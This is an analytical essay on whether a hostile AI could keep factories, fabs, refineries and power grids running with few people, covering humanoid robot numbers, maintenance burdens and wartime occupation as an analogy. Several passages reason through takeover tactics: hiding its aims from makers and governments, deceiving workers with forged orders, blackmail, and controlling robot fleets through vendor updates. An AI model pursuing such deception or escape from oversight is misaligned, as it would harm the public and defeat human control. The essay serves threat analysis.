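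Shipments can reach forecast levels without the robots becoming useful. Demand from laboratories, theme parks and trade fairs is limited, and growth could slow sharply once makers have met it. Unitree intends to build a plant for 75,000 humanoids a year, and Lei Jun wants large numbers of them in Xiaomi's factories within five years, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). Both plans depend on the robots doing enough useful work to justify their cost, and neither shows that they will.

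### A fleet for 2030

A low and a high projection bound the number of humanoids an AI might have available in 2030. Both start from about 21,000 robots built by the end of 2025. Of these, 16,000 were built in 2025, and some 5,000 are assumed to have been built earlier, based on the same trend.

On the low path, makers build 45,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and output then grows by 50% a year, which brings 2030 close to Goldman's forecast. On the high path, output follows Epoch AI's trend through 2026 and is still accelerating in 2027. The demand shock comes at the end of 2027. By the end of 2028, production reaches a rate of 500,000 a year, the limit set by today's gear supply. It then grows steadily and by the end of 2030 reaches 10 million a year, the top of the study's plausible range.

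| Year | Humanoids built, low path | Humanoids built, high path |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2025 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 2026 | 45,000 | 64,000 |
| 2027 | 68,000 | 150,000 |
| 2028 | 101,000 | 330,000 |
| 2029 | 152,000 | 1,160,000 |
| 2030 | 228,000 | 5,180,000 |
| Total | about 0.6 million | about 6.9 million |

The high total depends heavily on when the conflict starts, because three quarters of the robots are built in 2030. At the end of 2029 there would be only 1.7 million. The total also depends on the final growth rate. If production reaches only 1.5 million a year by the end of 2030, the bottom of the study's range, the total is about 2.4 million.

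Wear would reduce the low total more than the high one. Nobody knows how long a humanoid lasts in daily factory use, and Musk names service life as one of Optimus's unsolved problems. If robots last three years, those built before 2028 will have worn out by the end of 2030. That would leave about 480,000 in use on the low path and 6.7 million on the high path.

Even 6.9 million humanoids would equal only about 2% of the world's manufacturing workforce, or 6% if each robot again counts as three workers.

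### The four tests applied to humanoids

Humanoids are probably the easiest of the four kinds of machine for an AI to access remotely. They depend on recent software that their makers keep improving, and AgiBot and Unitree have built about three quarters of them. An AI that controlled these two companies' updates might therefore control most of the world's humanoids, whereas machine tools are scattered over hundreds of thousands of workshops. The warning by Vermeer and colleagues about software updates applies much more to humanoids than to welding arms. But humanoids need charging every three hours, so their owners could easily stop them by cutting off the power.

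Humanoids are meant to take on *new tasks*. They need no fixture, and AgiBot installed its robots on the tablet line in 36 hours, while converting an ordinary robot cell takes weeks. Learning a task takes longer than installation. Xiaomi spent four months raising the success rate at a single station from 90.2% to 98%, even though people had already chosen the task and arranged the workplace. But once one robot has learned a task, its maker can copy the software to every robot of the same model, so an AI that was much better at robot control could improve the whole fleet at once.

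A humanoid needs little *feeding* beyond electricity, and its main value to an AI would be in feeding other machines. A worker at Shenyang Machine Tool used to handle at most two machine tools. If every humanoid could do the same, today's 50,000 would keep about 2% of the world's numerically controlled machines supplied. In 2030, humanoids could supply about a quarter of those machines on the low path, and all of them on the high path with millions of robots left over. Almost none of today's robots could do the job, because choosing a block of steel, clamping it firmly and noticing that the last cut left a chip under the jaw is much harder than sorting covers at one station.

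No maker seems to have shown humanoids routinely repairing factory machines. Humanoids also add to the repair work, because each has dozens of joints that can wear out. Lei Jun says the average time between failures of Xiaomi's robots is improving but hasn't given the figure. A fleet could get spare parts from its broken robots for a while if other robots could take them apart, but replacing a gear inside a robot's wrist, which technicians do for now, is harder than anything in the Xiaomi or AgiBot trials.

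## The maintenance, repair and supervision that people still do

Robots can't yet repair factory machines on their own, so even the most automated plants employ people to look after the equipment. These people may spend little time making anything, but the machines would stop without them. How long an AI could run a plant alone depends largely on how quickly the machines would stop and how much work it would take to prevent that.

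### What a technician does in an automated plant

Workers most often go to a machine to clear a small stoppage. A part arrives crooked and jams in a chute, a gripper drops a workpiece, or dust on a sensor causes a false reading. The machine stops and signals for help. Someone opens the guard, removes the part, checks for damage and restarts the cycle. This may take only a few minutes, but the machine makes nothing until someone comes.

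Other jobs follow a timetable. Technicians change worn cutters, filters and belts, top up oil and coolant, and recalibrate machines that have drifted. Singh points out that a single fixture drifting out of tolerance can expose how fragile an automated line is. Less often, a motor or a bearing fails, and somebody has to find the fault, fetch the spare and fit it. People also unload deliveries and handle exceptions, such as a batch of steel slightly thicker than the one before.

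An AI could do much of the thinking in these jobs. Nieves describes engineers analysing performance data, tracing defects to their causes and deciding when to change a process, all of which an AI could do remotely if the plant had enough sensors. Software that predicts breakdowns would also help, but few plants rely on it. In interviews that Singh summarises, maintenance staff reported mostly pilot projects and narrow uses such as flagging odd readings.

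The manual part of a repair is harder to automate, because breakdowns vary and engineers designed most existing machines for human hands. A technician may have to find a connector behind a flange by touch, or undo a bolt inside a cabinet without seeing it. Today's robot grippers have almost no sense of touch, and stiff cables are hard for them to control. A mobile robot would also need something to clamp onto before it could loosen a seized bolt, since even a person can push about three times as hard when braced against something solid as when standing free.

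### A line of 100 machines, or 100 separate cells

Suppose each machine in a plant stops about once in 200 hours and needs a person to restart it. If 100 of them form a line with no stock of parts between them, one stopped machine halts the whole line, so the line stops every 200 ÷ 100 = 2 hours on average. It has a 2% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without stopping.

If the same 100 machines work independently, each with its own material, each stop removes only 1% of full output. If nobody restarts them, about 100 × e^(−t/200) are still running after *t* hours. Half have stopped after about 139 hours, or just under six days. About 43 are running after a week and three after 30 days. Before they all stop, they produce on average what all 100 would produce in 200 hours of full operation, compared with two hours for the line.

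Preventing this takes little work. If each restart takes ten minutes, the line runs about 92% of the time and the cells 99.9%. Either plant needs 11 or 12 restarts a day, which take about two hours in total. Without that work, an AI would probably lose the line on the first day and half the cells within a week.

Engineers often put *buffers*, stocks of half-finished parts, between machines so that a short stop doesn't spread. Suppose they divide the line into ten groups of ten machines and leave an hour's worth of parts between the groups. The other groups can then keep working through most ten-minute stops, and the line could run up to 99% of the time. Buffers help much less when nobody comes to restart the stopped machine. The groups further along use up the stored parts and then stop too, so the line keeps producing for at most four and a half hours longer on average.

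Spare parts don't extend the run unless someone fits them, but a spare machine that takes over automatically does. The table shows this for spares that don't wear until they are in use.

| Spare machines at each station | Time by which the line has an even chance of having stopped | Time until half of the independent cells have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 hours | 139 hours (6 days) |
| One | 24 hours | 336 hours (14 days) |
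| Two | 76 hours | 535 hours (22 days) |

Two spares at every station would let the line run for about three days, a little longer than the 66 hours at MTU's airfoil line. But the plant would need 300 machines to do the work of 100. Few owners would pay for that when a technician is much cheaper, so an AI is unlikely to find many such plants.

All these figures assume that machines stop independently of one another. A power cut, or a shared coolant system that runs dry, would stop every machine at once, including the spares.

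### How often real machines stop

Machines often run for more than 200 hours between breakdowns. A Chinese ministry official put the average for the country's high-end machine tools at 2,000 hours. A production line that needed 100 such machines all working would stop every 20 hours on average. If the 100 machines ran independently, half would still be working after 58 days, though they would run out of material and sharp cutters long before then.

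Minor stoppages are much more common, and figures for average time between failures usually exclude them. At the 99.9% success rate and 20-second pace that AgiBot reports for its tablet line, a robot would fail about every five and a half hours, though it may recover from some failures by itself. To need help only once in 200 hours, a station working at that pace would need a success rate of 99.997%, or one failure in 36,000 operations.

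The estimate of one stop every two hours may be too optimistic for a line that depends on robots like these. Companies rarely publish separate figures for failures that a machine fixes and failures that need a person.

Technician numbers are also hard to find. If each machine stopped once every 200 hours and took ten minutes to restart, one technician who did nothing else could in theory look after 1,200 machines. Real plants have many more people per machine. One Changan line has 60 people and 140 robots, or one person for every 2.3 robots, though many of the 60 probably assemble, inspect or fetch parts. FANUC's robot plant, with four supervisors per shift, is much closer to the theoretical figure.

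### How much of industry's work needs hands

Binder makes a broader estimate, asking what work would remain in an economy that put nearly everything it made into its own growth. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces the human labour in them with robots and computer chips. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry dominate the resulting economy, while consumer goods and most services almost disappear.

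In July 2026 Binder published a breakdown of the work such an economy would need. Binder listed the economy's occupations, split each into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs, and weighted each task by the number of people who perform it. Binder then sorted the tasks by what it would take to automate them.

| What the work requires | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
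| Nothing, because this economy doesn't need the task, or only a remote worker | over half |
| Operating a machine such as a car or a crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is field work done outdoors in uncontrolled surroundings, and 18% is in occupations that maintain, repair and install equipment. Manual work is 33% of all the labour, so maintenance and repair account for about 6% of the total. Binder considers this some of the hardest work to automate, and admits that the boundaries between the categories are rough, since factory workers also fix machines and maintenance crews do a lot of routine servicing.

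Binder concludes that a lack of suitable robot designs would probably not delay an automated economy for long. Only a few percent of the tasks would be entirely beyond today's machines, mainly work done by touch in places nobody can see, and the handling of cables and other floppy things. Designers could avoid some of these tasks by building machines from modules with simple connectors. A robot could then swap the broken module for a new one and leave the delicate repair for a workbench. Airlines and data centres already do many repairs this way.

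The conclusion depends on AI being able to do all the work a person could do remotely. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, much as a person can learn to drive an excavator. Binder adds that people have already shown what the robots' bodies can do by steering them through household chores. This is plausible for light work, but the demonstrations involve no power tools or digging, and a carefully staged video can't show how reliable a robot would be after a month in a factory.

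Judging the importance of work by its amount is also risky. The plant with 100 machines needed only two hours of restarts a day, but without them it would not have kept producing. Binder responds to a similar worry that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because automation would free them from the other 19 tasks. That is true only while the workers are there. If they all leave, nobody does the remaining task, which may be the one that keeps the other machines running.

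The breakdown also describes an economy that people and machines would build over several years, whereas an AI at the start of a conflict would have today's equipment. Over half of the work may not need a body, but people would first have to install sensors and connect many of the machines to a network. The same is true of the 14% that consists of perception and operating machines. Binder used a lot of judgement to sort the tasks, and the American averages behind the breakdown may not fit China, which has more industrial robots than any other country.

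### Chip factories

Chip factories, or fabs, are a hard test for unattended production because they are heavily automated but need constant maintenance. In a modern fab, vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and software routes each box. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and workers may never touch it.

The machines need much more attention than the wafers. Etching, for example, leaves deposits on the inside of a vacuum chamber. Technicians have to open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts, seal it and pump the air out again. They then run test wafers, because a chamber that is slightly out of specification can ruin every wafer processed in it.

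The 2022 Shanghai lockdown provided rare evidence of how many people this work takes. Chip companies kept their plants open by having workers live on site, cut off from the rest of the city. In the table, the figures for GTA, Hua Hong and Xinsheng come from Jin (2022), *Shanghai’s Chipmakers Reach 90% Capacity Amid Lockdown*; those for SMIC from the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC has two-thirds of Shanghai workers sleeping*; and those for TSMC from Evertiq's *TSMC returns to full speed operations at Shanghai fab*.

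| Company | People working | Period | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, one plant making chips for electric cars | almost 1,000 | two months from mid-March | full capacity |
| Hua Hong, five plants | 6,000 | over 50 days | production continued |
| Xinsheng, a supplier of silicon wafers | about 600 | from 27 March | a record in April |
| SMIC, one complex | over 60% of its workers | from mid-March | "normal", according to the company |
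| TSMC, one plant | 70% of its workforce | not stated | full speed |

Hua Hong's figure works out to 1,200 people per plant across all shifts. Not all of them were technicians, but even a plant trying to keep as few people on site as possible seems to have kept around a thousand. Newer fabs with more automated transport may need fewer people to carry wafers, but they also have more complicated machines to maintain.

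SMIC's output did suffer somewhat, and the company later warned that the lockdown could cut production by 5% that quarter, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC warns of lower production from Shanghai lockdown*. Still, two months at nearly full output with 30% to 40% of the workers missing is impressive. But it doesn't show that a fab could run without people, because the companies presumably kept the workers that production needed most.

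A deeper staffing cut did more damage in Xi'an, which went into lockdown in December 2021. The memory-chip maker Micron had to halve the staff on its packaging and testing line there, according to JW Insights' *Chinese city Xi'an's pandemic lockdown raises concern for DRAM and NAND memory*. Micron confirmed that the smaller on-site workforce had reduced its output (Evertiq's *Micron updates on the situation in Xi’an, China*). Packaging and testing generally take more manual work than making the wafers, so missing staff may have affected this line more than they would a fab.

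Fabs also depend on people outside the plant for spare parts. Jin describes a Shanghai supplier that runs 20 warehouses for more than 20 fabs in 12 cities. During the lockdown, it collected over 1,500 shipments of imported components from the airport and delivered about 3,700 core parts to more than 100 businesses. GTA needed a special pass from the city government to get its supplies through.

Without technicians, a fab's output would probably fall gradually at first, because the fab has several machines for most steps and can send wafers to the ones that still work. But every wafer has to pass through every kind of machine. Once the last working machine of any kind needed cleaning or repair, the fab could finish only the wafers that no longer needed that kind of machine.

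### Refineries, reactors and a power grid

BP's oil refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which can process 440,000 barrels a day, recently ran without much of its usual workforce. BP locked out about 800 unionised workers on 19 March 2026 after contract talks failed, and kept the refinery running with temporary workers (Reuters, *BP lockout at Indiana refinery stretches into second month*, 2026). The lockout was still going on after 221 days (Buganski, *BP Whiting refinery lockout reaches day 221*, 2026), and nearly 700 workers remained locked out four weeks later (Buganski, *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*, 2026).

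Many people have still been working at the refinery, though. The union's members made up only about a quarter of the people who normally work there, according to Bloomberg Law's *BP’s Whiting Refinery USW Workers Authorize Potential Strike* (2026). An article on Rep. Frank Mrvan's website reports that BP had also trained current and former employees as replacements. The only production problem that BOE Report (2026) mentions is a brief power outage in April that affected one processing unit.

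Exxon did much the same at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, where it locked out about 650 workers for ten months (Hart Energy). Before the lockout began in May 2021, the company trained managers and engineers from around the country to operate the refinery's units, and planned to bring them in one unit at a time (Inspectioneering, 2021). Managers and temporary workers then kept the plant running until the union accepted a contract in February 2022 (Inspectioneering, 2022).

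Both companies replaced the workers they locked out. The lockouts are good evidence that a plant can survive the loss of hundreds of experienced operators if it has months to prepare and can find other skilled people. An AI supported by a company or state might be able to do the same. An AI that had lost all its human help could not, and the lockouts provide very little evidence of how long a refinery would run without people.

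Nuclear operators made more explicit plans for missing staff in 2020. The French company EDF said it could run its reactors for 12 weeks with 25% of its staff absent, but for only two weeks with 40% absent (Farrar, Cihlář and colleagues, 2020, *Continued safe operation of nuclear power generation plants during the Covid-19 pandemic*). EDF never had to test these planning figures fully. They partly reflect the law, since regulators force a reactor to shut down if it has too few staff to run safely. An AI that ignored the regulators might keep a reactor running for longer, but with a growing risk of an accident that would end the AI's power supply.

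A nuclear plant can run for 12 to 24 months before it has to shut down to refuel, and several hundred extra workers, some of them specialists from abroad, typically come in to help with maintenance and inspection. EDF cut its forecast for French nuclear output in 2020 from between 375 and 390 terawatt-hours to about 300, partly because the pandemic disrupted this work and partly because it expected demand for electricity to fall by as much as 20% (World Nuclear News' *EDF lowers annual output forecast to 300 TWh*). It also expected output to stay below the original level for the next two years.

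Some supervision takes few people. For eight weeks in spring 2020, a team of 37 lived at the New York power grid's two control centres. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), from the grid's operator, lists 31 control-room operators, two managers, two people to look after the facilities and two caterers. They worked 12-hour shifts with seven people on duty at a time, as Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports, and served nearly 20 million people.

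An AI might take over most of what those seven people did, which was to watch displays and direct the flow of power. But none of the 37 had to repair a fallen line or run a power station, because workers outside that count did those jobs. In many plants, too, a few people in a control room depend on much larger crews to do the physical work.

### Moving goods between plants

Even a plant in perfect repair needs deliveries, and machines are taking over some of the transport. Warehouse robots are the most numerous of these machines. Amazon alone has over a million, and many newer ones can move among workers instead of staying behind a fence. But warehouse robots work inside buildings, and most carry shelves, carts or parcels that other machines or people have loaded.

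Driverless haul trucks carry ore at a growing number of mines. Komatsu and Caterpillar are among the makers, and the world fleet is probably in the low thousands. Mines suit these trucks because the routes are private, repetitive and have little other traffic. People still refuel and repair the trucks and change their tyres. The trucks are also far too large to deliver ore to a customer on public roads.

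Waymo's driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres and operate in more than ten American cities, so driving on public roads is no longer the main obstacle. But the company has to map each new city first, which slows its expansion. An AI would have more use for heavy lorries than for taxis, but far fewer of them run without a driver. At most plants, someone with a forklift would still have to unload a driverless lorry.

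## Capacity an AI could use through human workers

An AI could use willing human workers for tasks such as unloading lorries instead of relying on machines. About 330 million people work in the world's factories, where they already load, clean and repair the equipment. If each industrial robot counts as three workers, an AI that could direct one factory worker in twenty would have more labour than all five million industrial robots provide. This is the strongest reason to think that counting robots understates the industrial capacity an AI would start with.

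Counting workers also changes which allies would be most useful to an AI. The robot fleets and densities given earlier imply about 120 million factory workers in China and 12 or 13 million in the United States. China therefore has more than nine times as many factory workers as the United States, but less than six times as many robots.

### Why people might work for an AI

Many people could work for an AI without knowing it. A machinist who cuts brackets to a drawing often doesn't know what they are for, and the order looks the same whether a manager or an AI placed it. The firm pays the wages, and the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone to help. But the AI could lose this labour within hours if workers learned who was placing the orders.

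Other people might know that an AI was paying them and not mind, much as couriers already take their jobs from an app. But the AI could pay them only if a bank would process the wages. A government at war with an AI would probably freeze its accounts and make working for it a crime, so the AI could hire most easily before a conflict or on friendly territory.

Coercion is harder for an AI that can only act remotely. It could blackmail a few people, but keeping a whole factory of unwilling workers on the job usually takes armed guards. Those guards would have to be loyal humans or very capable robots.

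If a company or a state backs the AI, workers receive instructions through managers, courts and police whom they already obey, so few of them have to decide what they think of the AI. In practice, workers comply for a mix of reasons, and the same person might be well paid, a little afraid, and mistaken about who is giving the orders.

### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats AI-directed labour as the first stage of very rapid industrial growth, before robots can do most of the work. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch them work, advise each of them in real time, redesign the processes of whole factories, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains.

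| Source of the gain | Increase in output | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | A guess about how many office workers would switch to manual work once AI had taken over their jobs |

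The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to "about 10X". They call the work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods.

Each factor is open to doubt. The "best" workers in the first row are three standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 99.9% of their colleagues. Part of their advantage must be dexterity and long practice, which an earpiece can't supply. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations, because an AI couldn't quickly replace a badly run firm's old equipment. At that level, the papers they draw on give a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times. But some firms are productive because they hire good workers, so the first two rows probably count some of the same gain twice.

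Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output if they had to share the same machines. In a standard economic model in which labour accounts for 60% of output, twice the workers produce about 1.5 times as much. Multiplying that figure by the low ends of the other two ranges gives 1.5 × 1.7 × 1.5, or a little under four times today's output, provided there were enough steel and electricity.

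The estimate also assumes that people cooperate as they would in peacetime, agreeing to wear the cameras, follow the advice and change jobs. Forethought notes that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. An AI would have these gains on the first day of a conflict only if it had introduced the changes beforehand, and the factories' extra output would still depend on the same people continuing to cooperate.

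In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill still treat AI-directed labour as the first stage. They also discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in this kind of growth, and might win the industrial race after losing the race to build the most capable AI. A government that can order people into new jobs could presumably get more of the third gain than one that has to persuade them.

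### Thousands of people or tens of millions

An AI might need few human workers if machines did everything else. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that depends on just a thousand people, who do unskilled physical work wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces while the AI supplies the expertise. Lee agrees that something like this could work long before robots can replace people entirely, though he doubts that people would put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. If a thousand were enough, he argues, the AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use bad robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

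Cotra then supposes that millions of robots do most of the physical work and people handle the rest, just as people in today's most automated factories still pick things up and put them down. Lee says that thousands of people would still be too few, because mines, forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings all have small tasks that a robot can't finish, and these places are far apart. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee doesn't know whether the number of people needed is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

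Some arithmetic supports Lee's point about distance. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes about five workers, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker covers roughly 1,800 of them. If an AI's supply chain ran through 50,000 mines, plants, ports and substations (an invented figure), keeping one person at each site would take 250,000 workers, even if each had almost nothing to do. A thousand workers could cover only 200 sites. Travelling crews would reduce the number needed, but every breakdown would last until a crew arrived.

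Some sites need far more than one person at a time. Any one of Hua Hong's chip plants would need all thousand people, even with its reduced lockdown staffing.

The number of people an AI would need also depends on its goal. Cotra is considering a civilisation of AIs that maintains itself. An AI that only had to keep its existing chips running until it won a war would need fewer people, because it could abandon most mines and many factories for a few years.

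Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but neither offers a calculation. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how the number of people falls.

The number of human workers an AI needs determines whose help it would have to get. If it needs tens of millions, one or more large countries would have to cooperate. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

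Small groups are also easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows the truth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the plan in any month. A group of 1,000 then has a 90% chance of staying undiscovered that month, a group of 10,000 has a 37% chance, and a group of 100,000 has almost no chance. People who don't know whom they are working for add much less to this risk, so an AI might use far more helpers than it would have to trust with the truth.

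### What Germany got from occupied factories

The Second World War provides evidence of how much a hostile power can get from factories whose workers want it to lose. Peter Liberman studied occupation during the war in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), along with four other occupations of industrial societies in the twentieth century. He concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can suppress most resistance, whereas many scholars had assumed that modern nationalism makes conquest unprofitable by provoking strikes, sabotage and foot-dragging. According to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), the book's overall estimate is that a resentful vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

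France was the largest source of German gains in Western Europe. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts French payments to Germany at 19.5% of France's output in 1940, 36.8% in 1941 and 55.5% in 1943. The true shares were somewhat lower, because the output figures omit a substantial black market.

Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

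Germany obtained goods from French factories without having to run them itself. It made France pay 400 million francs a day for "occupation costs", far more than the occupation actually cost. The money went into an account at the French central bank, and German buyers spent it on French goods. Factory owners got orders and payment, and their workers got wages. Occhino and colleagues write that the collaborating government in Vichy considered this a lesser evil than violent seizure.

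Germany also used force, conscripting 649,000 French civilians to work in German factories. Together with prisoners of war, they made up about a tenth of the French labour force, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. The article also reports that fewer than 40,000 German officers, unfit or too old for the front, administered the whole of France until 1943, about one for every thousand inhabitants. French officials and police did most of the remaining administrative work, which suggests that an AI with a working government on its side would need few overseers of its own.

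German control had limits. Denmark, which Germany treated more gently for political reasons, delivered only about a tenth of its output. Dutch farmers hid a fifth to a quarter of what they produced. Scherner and White judge that such diversions did not greatly hinder the occupiers.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks, Liberman's most thorough critic, argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman's choice of cases favours his conclusion. Liberman's book covers only countries that an invader conquered and then tried to exploit. France fell in six weeks, and some of what made it easy to defeat probably also made it easy to exploit. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but Germany never conquered it. But an AI could choose hosts that were likely to comply, so Liberman's cases may be a fair guide to those hosts even if they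 are a poor guide to the world as a whole.

Brooks also finds the one case from after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, unconvincing as evidence that conquest is profitable. In 1988 a report that the Soviet Union was subsidising its allies there by $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Brooks expects conquest to become less profitable as economies depend more on skilled people, because machines that a conqueror carries off may be worth much less without the workers who know how to operate and service them. An AI that lost a plant's technicians would have the same problem. Even so, Brooks credits Liberman with showing that conquered people do not automatically resist.

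Alex Danchev, reviewing Liberman's book in Times Higher Education, objects that it defines profit too narrowly. Germany and Japan exploited their conquests successfully but still lost, because the conquests drew stronger countries into the war against them. Liberman accepts that this usually happens. An AI could likewise get a great deal out of captured factories and still be defeated by everyone else.

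### Where the comparison fails

Germany had already defeated the countries it occupied in the Second World War when it began exploiting them. Its soldiers could arrest strikers and shoot saboteurs, and Liberman thought the system could have lasted indefinitely if the army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not invaded. He found that less ruthless occupiers, such as France and Belgium in the first phase of their 1923 occupation of the Ruhr, gained little from conquest. At the start of a conflict, an AI would have only the army that its human allies or robots could provide.

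The gains also took time to arrive, with French payments peaking in the fourth year of the occupation. The quickest gain was loot, worth 154 billion francs at 1938 prices over the whole occupation, or roughly a third of France's yearly output before the war. Germany seized most of it in 1940, and about a third was military equipment. An AI might similarly gain more in its first weeks from goods already in warehouses than from what factories then produced.

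French workers could also hope to outlive the occupation. Collaborating was the lesser evil only because refusing could bring something worse and conditions might later improve. People who believed that an AI meant to kill everyone would not have this reason to keep working, so an AI with that aim would have good reason to hide it or to promise to spare its helpers.

Output also depends on supplies. Liberman blamed the decline of output in occupied Europe on a shortage of raw materials and thought resistance played little part. Germany took 92% of France's oil and cut off 40% of its coal. An AI whose ally lacked part of the supply chain would face similar shortages, even if the workers were willing.

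The comparison may also understate what an AI could do. Even in 1996, Liberman expected miniature microphones, video cameras and computerised records to help oppressors more than rebels. An AI might be able to watch every camera and read every message at once, which no occupier has been able to do, and so notice a planned strike before it began. It would still need people to make the arrests.

### Strikes, sabotage and power cuts

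Workers can greatly reduce a production line's output by working slowly. In the earlier example of a line of 100 machines, if technicians took an hour over each restart instead of ten minutes, the line would run 67% of the time instead of 92%. A hundred independent cells would lose little output, because each of them rarely stops. Slow work therefore does the most harm in plants that rely on production lines, such as those that make cars and presumably tanks.

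A strike is quicker, stopping the same line about two hours after the technicians walk out. The damage from sabotage can last longer, since someone who knows a machine well also knows which part takes months to replace. Outside the plant, a utility or an army can cut the power. All these measures become more likely once a conflict is in the open, which is when the AI would need the output.

Workers would not stop cooperating until they knew they were helping the AI, so its best defence might be to delay their finding out. On the first day of a conflict, a foundry three steps up the supply chain would receive the same orders as the day before, and a forged message from head office could explain away the rumours. The deception might last for days or weeks, but nobody has good evidence of how long, and people would quickly tell one another what they learned.

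Divided loyalties could last much longer. If a state backed the AI, its citizens would probably see the war as one against another country, with the AI as a weapon on their side. They might then see strikes as treason. People in the rest of the world might see the AI as a rogue machine, but they would not be running that state's factories.

People may also depend on firms that an AI runs. If those firms deliver a city's food or handle its payments, a government that shuts them down hurts its own population. A stoppage at a single carmaker, Jaguar Land Rover, cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion. The prospect of losses on that scale could make a government hesitate while it was unsure whether the threat was real. It would be a weak deterrent once the government was sure, because countries at war for their survival have accepted far greater losses.

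The replies are most convincing for an AI backed by a state and much less convincing for one without human allies. Once exposed, an AI without allies would have to rely on threats and on people who hadn't yet heard about the exposure.

### Robot factories built with consent

An AI could avoid most of these problems by having people build the robots first. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China follow the advice of superintelligent AI systems and convert civilian factories, much as countries did in the Second World War. Special economic zones fill with robots and robot factories, which are soon making a million robots a month. The zones grow faster because they trade with the ordinary economy. The AI turns on people only in 2030, when it no longer needs their work.

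The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the scenario assumes superintelligent engineering, which they leave out. A slower build-up would only make the AI wait longer.

In this scenario, human workers add to the AI's starting base by building machines before the conflict. An AI that turned hostile a year or two too early would have fewer robots and would still need the workers. The plan therefore requires the AI to hide its intentions from its makers and from two governments for years, while many people help build the zones. During that time, either government could insist on keeping the zones' power supply under separate human control.

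## How far dependence on people could fall by the 2030s

An AI that let people build its robots would have to wait until machines could also do the jobs that still need people. Forecasters disagree by decades about when that will happen, and more about robot hands, repairs and factory economics than about how intelligent AI will become.

### Three forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate each job as soon as AI can do it, because they adopt technology quickly and face little consumer regulation. If a supplier is slow, an AI company can take over that work itself. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years. Her forecast also includes the possibility that a superintelligent AI bypasses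 ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines.

In their debate, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Once somebody builds a prototype robot with all the necessary human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to fill the world with 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies.

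Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do all remote work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder forecasts that such an AI could soon learn to run robots, and that robot production could grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, although total economic output would take several years to double. Binder has also argued that if this AI arrived in 2036, millions of robots would already be at work.

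### What faster AI research would change

Forecast timelines for AI's mental abilities shortened sharply in November 2026. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means that a company forced to choose would keep its AI systems that do research over a team of the world's best human AI researchers. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

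The superhuman AI researcher is close to what Cotra calls parity in AI research. Planned Obsolescence had put parity around 2030, so the new forecast brings it forward by about three years. In Cotra's account, AI systems would then learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips, from far less data. The remaining work would mostly be making enough robots and installing AI in enough places.

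That remaining work probably can't happen the full three years sooner. Better AI can speed up the design of a factory, but somebody still has to build it. If the AI arrives sooner, fewer robots will also be available to it. On the projections given earlier, manufacturers will have built between 130,000 and 240,000 humanoids by the end of 2027, while Binder expects millions by 2036. Even if demand then soars, Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million a year plausible only by the end of 2030.

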